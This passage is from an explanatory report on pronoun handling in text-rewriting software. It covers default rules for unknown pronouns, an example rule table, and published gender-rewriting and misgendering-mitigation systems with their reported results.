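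The program also needs a rule for people with no entry in the record. Lauscher and colleagues recommend starting with a generic pronoun such as "they" and switching when the person gives another. The program could instead repeat the name. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of how to measure misgendering, classifies text that uses only names separately from misgendering, but its example is clumsy because one sentence after another begins "Casy likes".

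Starting with "they" makes sense when software writes a new text. When it edits an existing one, the safer default is to keep the pronoun of a named person, because the author probably had a reason for choosing it. A pronoun that a translation program guessed deserves no such trust. These rules would give the following results:

| Original wording | What the program knows | Result |
|---|---|---|
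| Any firefighter who loses his mask | "His" refers to nobody in particular | their mask |
| He opened the door | The Armenian original has no gender | They opened the door |
| Zachary, a fireman, said he would ring | The author chose "he", and the record has no entry | Zachary, a firefighter, said he would ring |
| Sam said he would ring | Sam has asked for "xe" | Sam said xe would ring |

Keeping "he" and "his" in the Wikipedia sentence would also make it clear that Zachary, not the parents, is opposed to commitments.

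### Systems that do part of the job

No published English rewriter appears to combine all three parts, but several systems have some of them. Rarrick and colleagues' 2024 rewriter uses GPT-4 to neutralise gendered words only for people whose gender the original-language text leaves open. For example, the Turkish word "kardeş" means a brother or a sister, while "kız kardeş" means a sister. If the original has "kız kardeş", the correct neutral translation is "They asked their sister if she would visit."

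They also tested sentences in which the original specified the gender of everyone the translation gendered, so GPT-4 should have changed nothing. When producing the neutral version, it left 88% of the Finnish translations unchanged, 84% of the Hungarian, 80% of the Turkish and 53% of the Persian. It often kept the noun but changed the pronoun, as in "the man has something under their coat" instead of "his coat". If such sentences counted as correct, the scores would be between 91% and 95%.

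Qian and colleagues trained a model on 98,583 rewrites by human annotators to change the gender of one person in a text. The user selects a word that refers to the person and a new gender, which can be "non-binary/underspecified". In one example, the model changed "Queen Victoria" to "King Victor" and changed her pronouns, but left her mother's gender unchanged. The model doesn't determine whose gender should change, so a developer would have to add a record of whom to change and a rule for unknown cases.

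*User-Centric Gender Rewriting* (2022) starts from users' preferences and changes Arabic sentences to match the gender of the speaker and the listener, but it offers only masculine and feminine forms. In *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) worked on meeting summaries, where a transcript may give people's names but not their pronouns. Their safeguards greatly reduced misgendering across 42 languages and dialects without making the summaries worse. The researchers regard "they" as a straightforward solution in English, but it would still be the wrong pronoun for a participant who has asked for "she".
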